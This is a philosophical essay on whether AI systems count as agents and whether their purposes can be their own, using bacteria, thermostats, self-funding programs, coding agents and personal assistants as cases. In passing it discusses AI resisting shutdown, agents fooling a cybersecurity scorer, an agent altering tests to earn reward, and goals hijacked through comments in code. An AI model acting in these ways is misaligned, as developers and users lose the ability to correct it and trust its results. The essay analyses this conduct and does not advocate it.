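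The first is individuality, meaning that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. We can treat the pen, paper, lamp and computer on a desk as one "workplace", but only because it suits us to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if every boundary depended on an observer like this, we would need a second observer to mark off the first, then a third, and so on forever. This partly answers Abel and colleagues, who thought that an agent's boundary always depends on a choice of frame. But it shows only that some things must mark themselves off without an observer's help, not that every agent must.

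The second condition, interactional asymmetry, is that the system be the active source of the interaction. One might think this means supplying the energy, but a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind. Nor will it do to check whether changes in the system come before changes around it and predict them. A woman who dives off a cliff and a woman who falls off it move in almost the same way, except in the first split second. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore say that an agent modulates the interaction, meaning that it changes the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other:

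dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that hold between them, such as the solid ground under the diver's feet. The first two equations are symmetrical, because each side affects the other. The third adds that, for some period T, the agent's own state changes some of the conditions, p. The diver uses her muscles to go from standing to falling, and gravity then pulls her down. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often decides what counts as a condition and what counts as just another variable, so this part of the definition is less independent of observers than the first condition suggests.

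The third condition is normativity. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her own tremors, but she isn't doing anything by shaking, because the tremor doesn't serve any norm of hers. A planet can't fail to follow the laws of physics, whereas an agent can fail, and the standard by which it fails has to come from the way the agent itself works and not from a designer or onlooker. Barandiaran and colleagues show with several examples that no two of the conditions are enough without the third:

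| Case | Marks itself off? | Active source? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
| Person with a tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming to food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Combining these conditions, they define an agent as a network of processes, each of which depends on another in the network, supports another, and would run down if left alone. The network also needs things from its environment, and it adjusts how it interacts with that environment in ways that help maintain some of its processes.

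López-Díaz and Gershenson think such accounts are too permissive, because a flame or a hurricane also persists and recovers from disturbances. A candle flame's heat vaporises wax, and the burning wax produces more heat, so the flame is arguably a network of processes that would each run down without the other. But it doesn't adjust anything when the wax gets low, so it fails the second half of the definition. López-Díaz and Gershenson would also require an agent to act in the light of possible futures, which is a stricter requirement than Di Paolo's cell has to meet.

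### A bacterium and a thermostat

A bacterium in sugary water meets the first condition because it makes its own membrane and enzymes. It swims in fairly straight runs separated by tumbles, each of which points it in a random new direction. It senses only whether the sugar concentration is rising or falling as it moves, and it tumbles less often when the concentration is rising. If it swims at 20 micrometres a second, and its runs last on average 1.5 seconds towards the sugar and 1 second away from it, then one run of each kind takes it 30 micrometres closer and 20 micrometres back. That is a net gain of 10 micrometres in 2.5 seconds, or 4 micrometres a second. By changing how often it tumbles, the bacterium changes how much sugar it will meet, which satisfies the second condition. It satisfies the third because it uses the sugar to rebuild itself, so swimming away from the sugar is a failure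 by its own standard.

The third condition is less secure than it looks. Adler found that *E. coli* also swims towards chemicals it can't use. That could just be a mistake, since anything with a norm can make mistakes. But Barandiaran and colleagues say in a footnote that a subsystem that regulates by a fixed norm, regardless of the state of the rest of the organism, acts as an external constraint on the organism. So their example is a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism. A sensor that steers *E. coli* towards a chemical whether or not the chemical feeds it looks more like the subsystem in the footnote. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open whether reflexes that are useful but work independently of everything else count as agency. If they don't, much bacterial swimming may not either, but if they do, it's hard to see why a fixed, built-in norm should disqualify a machine.

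The thermostat meets the conditions less well. Its parts don't make one another, and they would last for years unused. It arguably meets the second condition to a small degree, because it changes the room's temperature by switching on the heater. But its function comes from its designer or user, as López-Díaz and Gershenson point out. The thermostat is no worse off if the room drops to 5 degrees, though its owner is cold.

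Suppose the thermostat is in a mountain hut and runs on a battery that fails when it freezes. The thermostat keeps itself working by heating the hut. It still isn't an agent on this account, because an agent must make itself, and the thermostat's sensor, switch and casing don't depend on one another to exist.

### A library that talks

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three 2009 conditions to language models and think the models clearly fail them. They accept, however, that anyone who thinks of the mind as information processing will find it hard to deny that these models are agents.

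A language model isn't an individual in the required sense, because people build and maintain it, and running it doesn't change its weights. It is also unclear which thing to assess, and choosing the hardware doesn't settle this, because the hardware works the same way whatever it computes. The model has no norms of its own, because it isn't at risk of decay and its developers chose the error function used to train it. Barandiaran and Almendros add that models can often find their mistakes when asked, but don't notice them otherwise.

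They are more generous about interactional asymmetry. A prompt sets the model going, and it then rolls downhill to an output. But each output becomes part of the next input, so the model partly rewrites the landscape it is rolling through, and it does this more when engineers give it tools and memory. They compare it with the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and uses notes and photographs to regain the agency he has lost. (He is a living man, of course, so on their account he needs only part of his agency restored.)

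If a language model isn't an agent, we need another explanation for why talking to one is so unlike using a calculator. Barandiaran and Almendros call a language model an "interlocutor automaton", or a "library-that-talks". An automaton can carry out long sequences of operations without supervision, but it doesn't set its own norms. A language model learns from text that people wrote for their own purposes, and further training keeps its output within limits that people find useful. Its replies therefore have the structure of purposeful speech, although it has no concern for whether it achieves anything.

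Floridi had called such systems "agency without intelligence". At the IVADO symposium in 2026, Barandiaran suggested the reverse, that current AI may be "intelligence without agency", according to Facal's summary. They disagree partly about the word "agency", since Floridi doesn't require an agent to have anything at stake. Another speaker, Clémence Bergerot, applied nearly the same three conditions as Barandiaran to reinforcement learning. She found rudimentary versions of all three in programs that learn from rewards, although designers fix both the goal and the boundary between the program and its environment.

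Some of the analysis fits a coding agent badly. The agent's unprompted responses to failed tests strengthen its claim to be an active source, but they are weaker evidence of normativity, because the tests set the developer's standard and nothing in the agent deteriorates if the program stays broken.

The complaint about the error function is weaker than it seems, because bacteria didn't choose the natural selection that shaped them either. On this account, a bacterium's norm comes from how it works now. An accidental duplicate of a bacterium would need sugar as badly as the original does, unlike Butlin's accidental duplicate of a trained network, which has no goals. So Barandiaran and Almendros can't object to language models merely because someone else designed their training, and must argue instead that nothing is at stake for the models once they are trained.

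### Stinging bees and chess players

Living things sometimes act in ways that kill them. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, because the barbed sting stays in the skin and tears the bee's abdomen. Some strains of *E. coli* poison their rivals by bursting, which releases a toxin. These cases are awkward for Barandiaran and colleagues, because their definition requires each kind of interaction, taken separately, to help maintain some of the system's own processes, and stinging doesn't maintain any of the bee's processes.

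One reply is that the real agent is the colony, which does maintain itself, and that the bee is more like one of its white blood cells. This reply fits the bursting bacterium poorly, because its relatives may be scattered around it without forming a larger organism. A better reply is that an agent must be the kind of thing that maintains itself, but needn't do so in every action. That seems right about bees, but it gives up the claim that self-maintenance explains the norm for success. A sting that drives off a bear succeeds even though the bee dies, so something other than the bee's own survival determines what counts as success.

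A grown animal also does many things that have nothing to do with survival, and people do more, like the chess player who stays up all night over a lost position. Barandiaran and colleagues anticipated this and held that agents can maintain habits as well as bodies. Practice sustains a habit, habits support one another, and together they form an identity that a person can maintain or fail to maintain. Barandiaran and Almendros give the example of someone who thinks of himself as a philosopher and struggles to write his lines correctly. In the same way, a bad move would be a failure by the chess player's norms. The idea even covers some sacrifices, since a man who dies because he won't renounce his faith is maintaining his identity by giving up his body.

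It applies less easily to a man who gives up smoking, since he is trying to destroy a habit. One could say that he is protecting another part of his identity, perhaps as a father. But if any action can be said to protect some part of a person's identity, the requirement rules nothing out.

Habits might also allow a machine to count as an agent. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, notes that the three conditions don't mention being alive, and Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Suppose the coding agent rewrites its notes after each session, and the notes include an instruction to copy its working rules into the next version. That instruction survives because the agent follows it. A chain letter survives in much the same way, but it isn't an agent because it can't respond to being ignored. If the coding agent detected that its rules were dropping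 out of the notes and changed how it worked to keep them, it would have something like a self-maintaining habit without having a metabolism.

### Programs that pay their own way

Engineers have begun to use "self-maintenance" to mean that an agent pays its own running costs. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes AI agents that earn money and spend it on computing power, and calls them "genuinely autonomous agents capable of self-maintenance and scaling". A few such agents are already looking for work. In September 2026 the philosopher Henry Shevlin posted an email from Pip, an agent that was "about 12 days old" and was seeking freelance work to pay for its tokens. Bronsdon (2026) describes hiring Pip in *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’*.

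In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki (2026) reports a much simpler agent that must pay to keep running, and compares it with the three conditions. The agent is a neural network with 416 weights that runs on a test version of Solana, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. At every step, the software takes 10,000 units from the agent's account, and it refuses the next step if the balance isn't above 10 million. The account held 12 million units at the start and 10.32 million after 168 steps, so another 32 steps would have stopped the agent. When Suzuki drained a second agent's account below the limit, the ledger rejected that agent's next step.

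Suzuki doesn't think this gives the agent a norm of its own. The operator supplied the money, the agent had no way to earn more, and someone else wrote the rule that stops it. A parking meter also stops when the money runs out, though it has no stake in getting more. Suzuki argues that an agent can have its own norm only if it produces the organisation whose survival sets that norm.

The simulated agents in *AI Agent Economics* (2026) need energy to keep operating, and they can affect their own situation. Without any economic instructions, they began to produce things, trade, and temporarily help one another. This is closer to Di Paolo's adaptivity, although here too the experimenters decided that an agent without energy would stop.

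Relying on others can't disqualify these programs, because a bacterium doesn't make its own sugar either. But the bacterium turns that sugar into enzymes and membrane itself, whereas a program pays a company whose staff replace the broken disks. A man who lives on his wages also depends on farmers and surgeons, but his body still does most of its own rebuilding.

Suppose, though, that a successor to Pip earns its rent, raises its prices when funds are low, and moves to another company's servers when the first company fails. Running lets it earn, earning lets it pay, and paying keeps it running, so none of these would last long without the other two. These processes form an interdependent network that adjusts its dealings with the world to keep itself going, and the 2009 definition doesn't require them to be chemical. The file with the program's weights would survive bankruptcy, but that doesn't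 mean the program was never in real danger. Some bacteria form spores that last for years with hardly any metabolism, yet an active bacterium still has something to lose.

Barandiaran and colleagues' definition might therefore have to count a self-funding program as an agent, so the program isn't really a counterexample to it. Someone who wants to exclude the program can require that an agent make its own material parts, but then they need to explain why making parts matters when paying for them doesn't.

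### Avoiding shutdown

A system can try to stay switched on without maintaining itself in any of these senses. Stuart Russell's example is a robot told to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is off, so it has a reason to stay on, and nearly any other task would give it the same reason. Staying on is only a means to finishing the task, like having enough disk space. A coding agent whose only goal is to get a program working should accept being shut down once the program works, or earlier if a better agent is ready to take over. A bacterium, by contrast, doesn't stay alive in order to complete some further task.

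Self-maintenance doesn't require a wish to continue. A patient under a general anaesthetic isn't trying to survive, but her body goes on replacing its cells. If an AI system resisted being turned off, that would be some evidence that it had a goal and understood what would get in the way, but it wouldn't show that the system produced itself. Even the evidence of a goal might be weak, since a model can also imitate stories about machines that are afraid to die. Functionalists can debate what such resistance shows about agency without settling anything about life. According to Facal, some participants at the IVADO symposium thought that apparent resistance to shutdown might be a sign of emerging agency, while others replied that behaviour alone doesn't justify attributing real desires.

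### A drive that nobody specified

Most artificial systems get their direction from a prompt or a reward. In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) asked whether a system could instead acquire a direction just because some of its behaviours last longer than others. The "id" is a component that would determine whether an agent carries on, stops or changes course, while a language model would do the reasoning. Shkolnikov tested only the id, using a simulated body in a virtual Petri dish.

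A tiny controller steers the body. Each controller has a limited lifetime, which runs down twenty times more slowly near food. When it expires, a mutated copy of a randomly chosen living controller takes over the body at its current position and speed. Controllers receive no reward or instruction to find food, and they cannot observe how long they have left. Selection still favours finding food, as Shkolnikov acknowledges, because a controller that spends three quarters of its time near food lasts about 3.5 times as long as one that never goes there (1 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.75)), and so has more chances to leave copies.

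Each condition had 2,048 lineages and ran for 100 lifetimes, and Shkolnikov repeated it three times. In the first world, a weak built-in push carried the body roughly towards the food. The controllers that took over pushed backwards at a constant rate, which kept the body too slow to turn and left it just inside the feeding area. They didn't learn to steer by their sensors, although Shkolnikov had designed the sensors for steering and a hand-built controller that used them did better.

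In the second world the built-in push relied on outdated information, so this trick stopped working. The controllers, which had only twenty adjustable numbers each, came to use the local signal from the food. At first they spent 3.4% of the time near food, and by the end they spent 68%, 74% and 86% in the three runs. A constant push could achieve at most 40.5%.

The third world began with controllers that had learned to use the signal. Halfway through, Shkolnikov swapped the signal's left and right. Populations that could no longer mutate fell below 1%, while those that could still mutate, at a rate that could itself evolve, recovered to above 40.5% in all three runs. In another test, the food moved to a source that had none before. The populations that could still mutate reached 80%, 54% and 72%, compared with 43%, 17% and 20% for those that could not.

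Three runs show that this can happen, but they are too few to show how reliably it does. Populations whose mutations had a fixed size did much worse in some runs than in others. Shkolnikov says the experiment doesn't show an individual controller preserving itself, and applies "agency" only to the lasting process made up of the population and its bodies.

That process has a weak claim to maintain itself. Food slows the clock because Shkolnikov wrote a rule that makes it do so, much as Suzuki wrote the rule about the account. The body never decays, and the simulation replaces each controller that expires, so a population continues even if it is very bad at finding food. The adaptation also happens outside the lifetime of any one controller, whereas Di Paolo's cell detects that it is in trouble and responds within its own lifetime. When the signal was reversed in Shkolnikov's simulation, a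 controller that had relied on it kept steering away from the food until it expired.

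## Must an agent's purposes be its own?

Shkolnikov wrote the rule that made food worth finding, although nobody told the controllers to look for it. Many people would say that every AI system likewise works towards ends that someone else chose, however well it plans and however long it lasts. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) describes AI systems as complex tools that carry out an externally set purpose, and warns that calling them agents distracts from the companies and authorities that use them for purposes of their own. *Machine Intentions* reports that philosophical sceptics ask how a mere artefact could act of its own accord when its design specification completely determines its purpose.

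The warning about companies may be right whether or not AI systems are agents. A firm that sends a courier on a dangerous errand is responsible for the danger, but the courier is still an agent.

### Three meanings of "set by others"

Someone who says that others set an AI system's goals may only mean that a person gave it an instruction. Coding agents do most of their work on instruction, but we learn little about the agents from this, because an agent would be no different if a developer had a timer start it every morning with a task picked at random from a list.

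The objection may instead be that training instilled the system's tendencies. These can persist despite conflicting instructions. Devstral-small, for example, still tended to write a test before patching a bug when instructed to write the patch first.

The objection may instead be that nothing matters to the system, including whether it succeeds. Facal reports that at the IVADO symposium, Bergerot gave as a criterion of agency that an agent's behaviour must aim at outcomes that matter for the agent.

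Where a goal came from doesn't determine whether it is the agent's own. A woman whose parents made her practise the violin as a child may now love playing it, so the goal matters to her even though it came from them. And if a thermostat's owner rolls dice to choose its setting, no person has chosen the temperature, but that doesn't make it the thermostat's own choice.

| Case | Did a person choose the goal? | Did others instil the tendency? | Does the outcome matter to the system? |
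|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with a random setting | No | Yes, its designer did | No |
| Violinist who loves playing | Her parents did at first | Yes, her parents did | Yes |
| Clerk who hates filing | Yes, his manager did | Partly | Only because of his pay |
| Coding agent repairing a program | Usually | Yes, its developers did | People disagree |

An agent's purposes don't become its own just because nobody else chose them, and an agent doesn't have to start without goals. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil accept that every autonomous system begins with goals it was given. They think agents differ from other autonomous systems because agents develop further goals while pursuing the original ones, and these new goals influence what they do next. In their view, the new goals make an agent's actions more authentic because they result from how this particular agent has gone about its work.

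*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) similarly distinguishes levels of agency. A system may pursue a goal, switch between goals, generate goals, or, at the highest level, determine its own actions as an agent. The coding agent arguably generates a goal when it discovers that an earlier edit wiped users' settings and adds restoring them to its list. But it restores them because the developer wants a working program, and some philosophers think the new goal therefore has no independence.

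### Cochrane on sub-goals

The philosopher Tom Cochrane argues in Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026) that whether AI systems have minds depends on whether they have goals of their own. He starts from Franz Brentano's view that every mental state is about something. Cochrane thinks that perceiving and thinking are things we do, because in both we try to pick out some part of the world. He concludes that a mental state is a task someone performs to achieve a goal. He adds that to say AI systems have their own goals, we would have to be convinced that those goals do not depend on a human.

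Cochrane accepts that AI agents develop complex and unexpected sub-goals, but he thinks these mean nothing apart from the aims that people set. He compares them to moves in football, where running past a defender has no point unless the player is trying to score, and scoring is just getting a ball across a line unless people are playing football. Real agents, he argues, have goals because they care about things, as when someone goes to a bakery because she is hungry. He traces this ability to generate goals to the way living things keep themselves alive.

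A sub-goal depends on a larger goal in people as much as in machines, so the important question is whose goal the larger one is. The football example doesn't settle this, because the player wants to score even though other people wrote the rules that make scoring worth anything, and he may have taken up the game because his father insisted.

The attack on Hugging Face is also awkward for Cochrane. OpenAI was presumably testing how good its agents were at cybersecurity, and an agent that fooled the scorer would have ruined the measurement. The attack therefore served no aim of the people who set the test. It makes sense only as a means to passing, which was the agents' goal but not quite what their developers wanted. Cochrane can reply that the developers produced this goal by training the agents, but he then has to count a tendency they instilled by mistake as an aim they set.

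Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, explains how instrumental goals can arise without becoming the system's own. Aristotle held that natural things have a source of change within them, so an oak grows and reproduces by its nature. A bed has no such source, and its purpose comes from the people who make and use it. But to serve that purpose, a bed has to be stable and roughly level. Aristotle called this hypothetical necessity, meaning that something must be so if a certain end is to be achieved.

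Fourie applies this to AI. If developers reward a system for completing long tasks and then put it where resources are scarce, acquiring resources may become necessary even though nobody asked for it. The developers, the company that deploys the system and the user may also impose different ends, which can combine in ways that none of them intended. Other unexpected behaviour may be accidental, as when a man goes to market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who repays a debt.

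This is a good reason not to infer that an unplanned goal belongs to the system. But it also makes "imposed" a very broad word. When behaviour arises by accident, nobody has imposed it in the ordinary sense, and the system may have done no more to make it its own than the thermostat did in the dice example. GPT-OSS-20B's habit of picking up useless keys may be like this. If the habit came from games in which keys open doors, it no longer serves its original purpose, but nobody would conclude that the model collects keys for its own reasons.

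### Shea's two kinds of purpose

Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, takes a less dismissive view of AI systems than Cochrane does. The essay summarises his paper *Agency, AI, and acting for a purpose of the agent's own*, in *Mind & Language*. Shea thinks that organisms and AI agents both have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, which also cause things to happen. On his view, the coding agent literally edits a file in order to make a test pass. But current AI agents, unlike biological ones, act for purposes that others impose on them rather than purposes of their own.

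According to Shea, purposes of one's own arise in nature "in synergy with goal-directed behaviour", and current AI systems lack this synergy. A fox shows how this synergy might work. It hunts because it is hungry, and the food keeps it alive to hunt again. Its behaviour helps to sustain the animal that has the goal, and foxes have this goal partly because eating kept earlier foxes alive. The coding agent's repairs, by contrast, mainly benefit the developer, and whether they succeed today does not affect the agent's weights tomorrow.

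Shea's earlier work suggests that learning alone can't make a system's purposes its own. *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) describes three natural processes that can give a system's outcomes a function: natural selection, the survival of the organism, and learning from feedback. Reinforcement learning is a form of learning from feedback, so a trained network could have functions on that account too. This fits Shea's new claim that AI systems have purposes, but something else has to make those purposes the systems' own.

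Shea denies that a misaligned goal, meaning one that differs from what the developers wanted, is a purpose of the system's own. Suppose developers want working software but reward an agent whenever the tests pass, and the agent learns to alter the tests. It now has a goal that they would reject. But it got that goal because of what they rewarded, and achieving it does no more for the agent than achieving the intended goal would have done.

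Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that living systems can set intrinsic goals because they manufacture themselves, and that artificial "agents" won't become proper agents. Shea agrees that only living things have purposes of their own at present, but he thinks the source of such purposes isn't confined to organisms. In his view, AI systems could develop in that direction, and there are already "tiny hints" of it. He would prefer that we build more powerful tools instead and leave living things as the only source of purpose.

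It may be hard to tell when an AI system has crossed this line. Companies keep and improve the models that customers find useful, so a model's success can already help to keep its series going. This is a little like the fox, except that success depends on what customers want. Breeders similarly chose dogs that were good at herding because shepherds needed them, yet a collie with no sheep may try to herd the children. A purpose that people selected for their own benefit seems to have become the dog's. One explanation is that the dog already had needs and feelings, and breeding attached herding to them. If that is right, selection by customers won't be enough to give a language model purposes of its own, because it may have no needs or feelings to attach them to.

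### Agentic and agentive systems

Some engineers want to build the kind of system that Shea would prefer us to avoid. *Critique of Agent Model* (Xing, Deng and Hou, 2026) distinguishes "agentic" systems, whose competence comes from workflows that engineers build around them, from "agentive" ones, whose capabilities arise from within. It compares systems on five dimensions: goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning. Xing, Deng and Hou argue that real agency requires a system to have internalised all five.

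Xing and colleagues propose a system that would break large goals into smaller ones, let its identity change over time and use a separately trained model of the world to simulate what might happen. A learned component called a configurator would regulate the system, a job that a scaffold might otherwise do. Downes (2026) quotes their description of learning as "continuous and endogenous". The system would adjust its weights as it worked, and would also train on simulated situations. Xing and colleagues still want people to oversee such systems.

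However, a goal doesn't become a system's own just because the system has internalised it. Suppose one coding agent runs the tests after every edit because its scaffold forces it to, and another does so because its developers trained it to. The second would follow the rule without a scaffold forcing it to, but developers chose the rule for both. Breaking a goal into smaller ones wouldn't satisfy Cochrane either, since the smaller goals would still serve the one the system was given. Conversely, a woman who needs an alarm clock and a to-do list to get through her day may still be pursuing ambitions that are entirely her own.

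Continuous learning could make a bigger difference. If a coding agent's weights changed with its own successes and failures, two agents that started out identical could end up with different goals that their developers hadn't chosen in detail. The history of those goals would be much more like the history of a person's goals.

### Nobody chooses their first goals

That comparison also counts against the original objection, because people's goals come from outside them too. Facal reports that the philosopher Jeff Sebo warned at the IVADO symposium against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, who are also shaped by biology, upbringing and other outside influences.

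Acting on instructions can't disqualify anyone from being an agent, since most adults spend their working days on tasks that someone else assigned. Having tendencies that came from outside can't disqualify anyone either. Humans evolved a taste for sugar and a fear of heights, and parents and teachers spend years getting children to share, tell the truth and care about their work. Nobody could have chosen all of their values for themselves, because they would have needed some values to make the first choice.

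Developers deliberately give a model its goals, whereas evolution has no intentions, but this difference doesn't determine whether the goals are the model's own. Suppose a couple could choose an embryo with genes that made a love of music likely. If their daughter grew up to love music, the love would still be hers, although they had planned it. And a model wouldn't have purposes of its own just because its developer had loaded the wrong file and trained it by accident.

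Developers also have much more control over a model than parents have over a child. They can test thousands of responses, change the ones they dislike and undo the change a week later. This is a good reason to worry about how developers use their power. But if a woman's parents had been unusually good at shaping her aims, she would still have those aims, and we would judge whether they were her own by how she related to them now, for example by whether she endorsed them on reflection.

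The reply that people didn't choose their goals either is harder to use against the claim that nothing matters to an AI system. Evolution explains why burns hurt, but they still hurt the person who has them, whether or not she chose to mind. If nothing is good or bad for a language model, how people got their goals doesn't change that.

Evolution and developers also select for different things. *The Resource Frame* criticises the habit of expecting any intelligent system to behave like a creature, with its own goals, an urge to preserve itself and a dislike of constraints. Animals that didn't look after themselves left fewer descendants, whereas developers select models for being useful to others, and a model can be very useful without looking after itself at all. Both people and models owe their tendencies to something outside them, but only evolution systematically favoured beings that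 care what happens to them. Developers might still produce such a being by accident, or because caring turned out to be useful.

### An employee and a coding agent

Imagine an app that reminds people to take their medicine. A bug sends some reminders twice, and a manager tells an employee to stop the duplicates by the end of the day. The only fix she can finish in time limits everyone to one reminder a day. This would stop 400 duplicates a day, but also 300 evening reminders for people who take their medicine twice a day. A coding agent in another office gets the same instruction for the same program and discovers the same problem.

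Suppose the employee and the coding agent both write to the manager, explain the danger and ask for two more days to write a better fix. The newsletter essay *What LLMs mean for "Agency"* argues that agents, unlike tools, can at least sometimes make autonomous judgements, and that employers hire people partly because they need such judgements. Both seem to have made one here. The manager hadn't thought about evening reminders, so neither was simply carrying out a decision the manager had already made.

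Both the coding agent and the employee may only have worked out what the manager really wanted. To see whether either had a reason apart from the manager's wishes, suppose the manager replies that the quick fix should go out anyway.

Suppose an employee and a coding agent both refuse to release a quick fix that could harm users. Developers trained the agent to avoid harming people, but the employee's parents taught her the same thing, so training alone is no reason to dismiss the agent's refusal. We can still ask how deep the concern goes in each case. If the agent's standing instructions mention protecting users, researchers could delete that line and run the task again. If the agent then released the fix, its concern came from the instructions. If it still refused, training is a better explanation. Researchers could also check whether it points out similar dangers in unrelated tasks, as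 someone who cared about users would.

Saebo and colleagues' coding experiments suggest that agents would vary in how far their purposes are their own. GPT-5 mini drifted towards security but not away from it, so its preference for security probably didn't come from the instructions. Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes gave up users' privacy because of comments in the code. If an employee did that so easily, we would conclude that she had little concern for users in the first place.

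Facal reports another difference, which Marion Korosec-Serfaty drew from research on professional decisions. People are accountable for their judgements and can justify and defend them. The coding agent can defend its refusal too, and the manager can check whether its argument is sound. But if its judgement is terrible, nobody can take away its licence or make it pay compensation. This is partly a result of current law, and changing the law wouldn't by itself give the coding agent purposes of its own.

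The larger difference is that the employee has aims outside the task. She took the job for reasons unrelated to the manager. She may need the money, or her father may use the app. Fixing the bug is a sub-goal for her too, but it serves aims she would still have if the company closed tomorrow. If the developer cancels the coding agent's task, the agent usually has nothing else to do. (An agent like Pip, which looks for work to pay for its tokens, is a partial exception.) The employee may also lose her job if she refuses, and what she is willing to lose is good evidence of how much she cares. We can't apply the same test to the coding agent until we know whether it has anything to lose.

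None of this shows that each action must serve a purpose of the agent's own. If the employee had disliked the app, not cared about its users and fixed the bug only because her manager told her to, she would still have acted. At most, an agent needs some purposes of its own, and even that is doubtful. A soldier so devoted to his commander that he wants only what the commander wants still acts when he digs a trench. But he also gets cold and hungry, and nobody has shown that anything comparable happens to a coding agent.

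## Which current AI systems count as agents, and on which account?

We can apply most of these requirements to a coding agent without knowing whether anything matters to it. But we have to decide what we are judging. A name like "Claude" can refer to a file of weights, to one conversation, or to a product with its own memory, computer and schedule, and the results for these three differ on nearly every requirement.

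### Choosing the unit

The best candidate for an agent is usually the scaffolded system together with its notes. A model by itself can only propose commands, as OpenAI explains in its description of the shell tool, and a single instance doesn't last the whole day.

Whichever unit we choose, we have to apply every requirement to that same unit. If we say that a coding agent plans because there is a plan in this instance's activity, persists because the weights do, and learns because its developers are training a new version, no single thing has met all three requirements. The model's plans and the notes count as part of what the scaffolded system does, since it contains both, but the developer's work doesn't. If the developer reads every error message and tells the agent what to try next, the agent isn't recovering from errors by itself.

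Four facts about the unit do most of the work in reaching a verdict:

- **What it remembers.** This includes where the record is, who writes it and whether the system uses it later.
- **Who can change its goals.** Developers can do it through training and users through instructions, but a stranger may also manage it with a comment in a file.
- **What happens when conditions change.** The system may try another route, carry on regardless, or stop because the goal no longer has a point.
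- **What keeps it running.** It could be a power supply, a schedule, a paying customer or the system's own activity.

### Dots and Muse

Meta launched a personal agent called Muse on 8 September 2026, and OpenAI launched Dots three weeks later. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) describes such agents as what technology companies want to sell after chatbots, which answer questions but don't act for the user. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra powers each dot, which browses the web from a separate computer in the cloud. It also says that each dot has plugins for over 4,000 apps. A user can talk to the same dot through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams.

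Both products have lasting memory. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot starts with what ChatGPT already remembers about the user and learns how they like to work. Meta's *Introducing Muse* says that Muse can act on a detail someone mentioned only once, such as a friend's dietary restrictions, but that people can tell it to forget things.

Users set both agents' goals and choose how much the agents may do alone. They can also pause a dot at any time. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes an example in which a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. The dot checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

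Both agents keep running on the companies' servers when nobody is talking to them. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, reports that dots review connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations, but that this unprompted work is read-only. So a dot can find the cheaper television by itself, but it has to check with the user before acting on it.

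Most of the information in this section comes from companies' descriptions of their own products, but *OpenAI's Dots* (Voorhees, 2026) gives a user's account. Voorhees's dot, which he named Puck, asked for permission whenever a task needed a new tool. Each user could have only one dot, with one continuous conversation, which soon became hard to search. When an idea grew into a large project, Voorhees moved it to a separate thread in Codex and left Puck to manage it. Whether the Codex thread then counts as part of Puck depends on the question. We have to include the thread to say what wrote the code, but not to say what remembers Voorhees's preferences.

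### The verdicts

In the table, "disputed" means the accounts give different answers on the same facts, or the evidence supports more than one reading. "Partly met" means the system has some of what the requirement asks for. The coding agent and the personal agent are scaffolded systems. The members of the group share a record of their plans and have a way to settle disagreements.

| System | Behaviour | Inner goal states | Persistence | Planning commitment | Authorship | Self-maintenance | Own purposes |
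|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Disputed | Not met | Met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Bacterium | Partly met | Disputed | Met | Not met | Not met | Met | Met |
| Single chatbot reply | Partly met | Disputed | Partly met | Not met | Disputed | Not met | Not met |
| Day-long coding agent | Met | Partly met | Met | Partly met | Disputed | Not met | Disputed |
| Always-on personal agent | Met | Partly met | Met | Partly met | Disputed | Not met | Disputed |
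| Group of cooperating AI agents | Met | Disputed | Partly met | Partly met | Disputed | Not met | Disputed |
| Adult human | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |

Dennett counts a thermostat as a very simple intentional system, but Kenton and colleagues exclude it because it wouldn't adapt if the heater began to cool the room. A bacterium's behaviour is slightly closer to an agent's. If its swimming depends on its metabolism, it will stop pursuing a chemical that no longer feeds it, but it can't work out a new way of moving if swimming stops working. Its inner states are harder to judge. It registers whether sugar is rising or falling, and this information can be wrong, but the signal directly controls how often it tumbles. Newen and Starzak require a belief to be separable from any particular desire, and by that standard the signal is hardly closer to a belief than the thermostat's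 switch is.

The thermostat easily meets the persistence requirement, since it can last thirty years, but persistence counts for little unless a system has something to carry forward, such as a plan or a lesson. The bacterium also persists until it divides in two, like the man in Parfit's thought experiment whose brain is divided. Nobody thinks this division casts doubt on whether the bacterium was swimming towards food beforehand.

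A single chatbot reply gets "partly met" for behaviour because the model would have written something else if the question had been different, but it can't try again if the reply fails. Its inner states are disputed. Claude planned to end a line of verse on "rabbit", but a plan for a word is very different from a belief or a desire about the world. The evidence is stronger for the coding agent, which can write down a goal, find out that it was wrong about a test and correct its notes. It still gets only "partly met" because changing what a system has written doesn't always change what it does.

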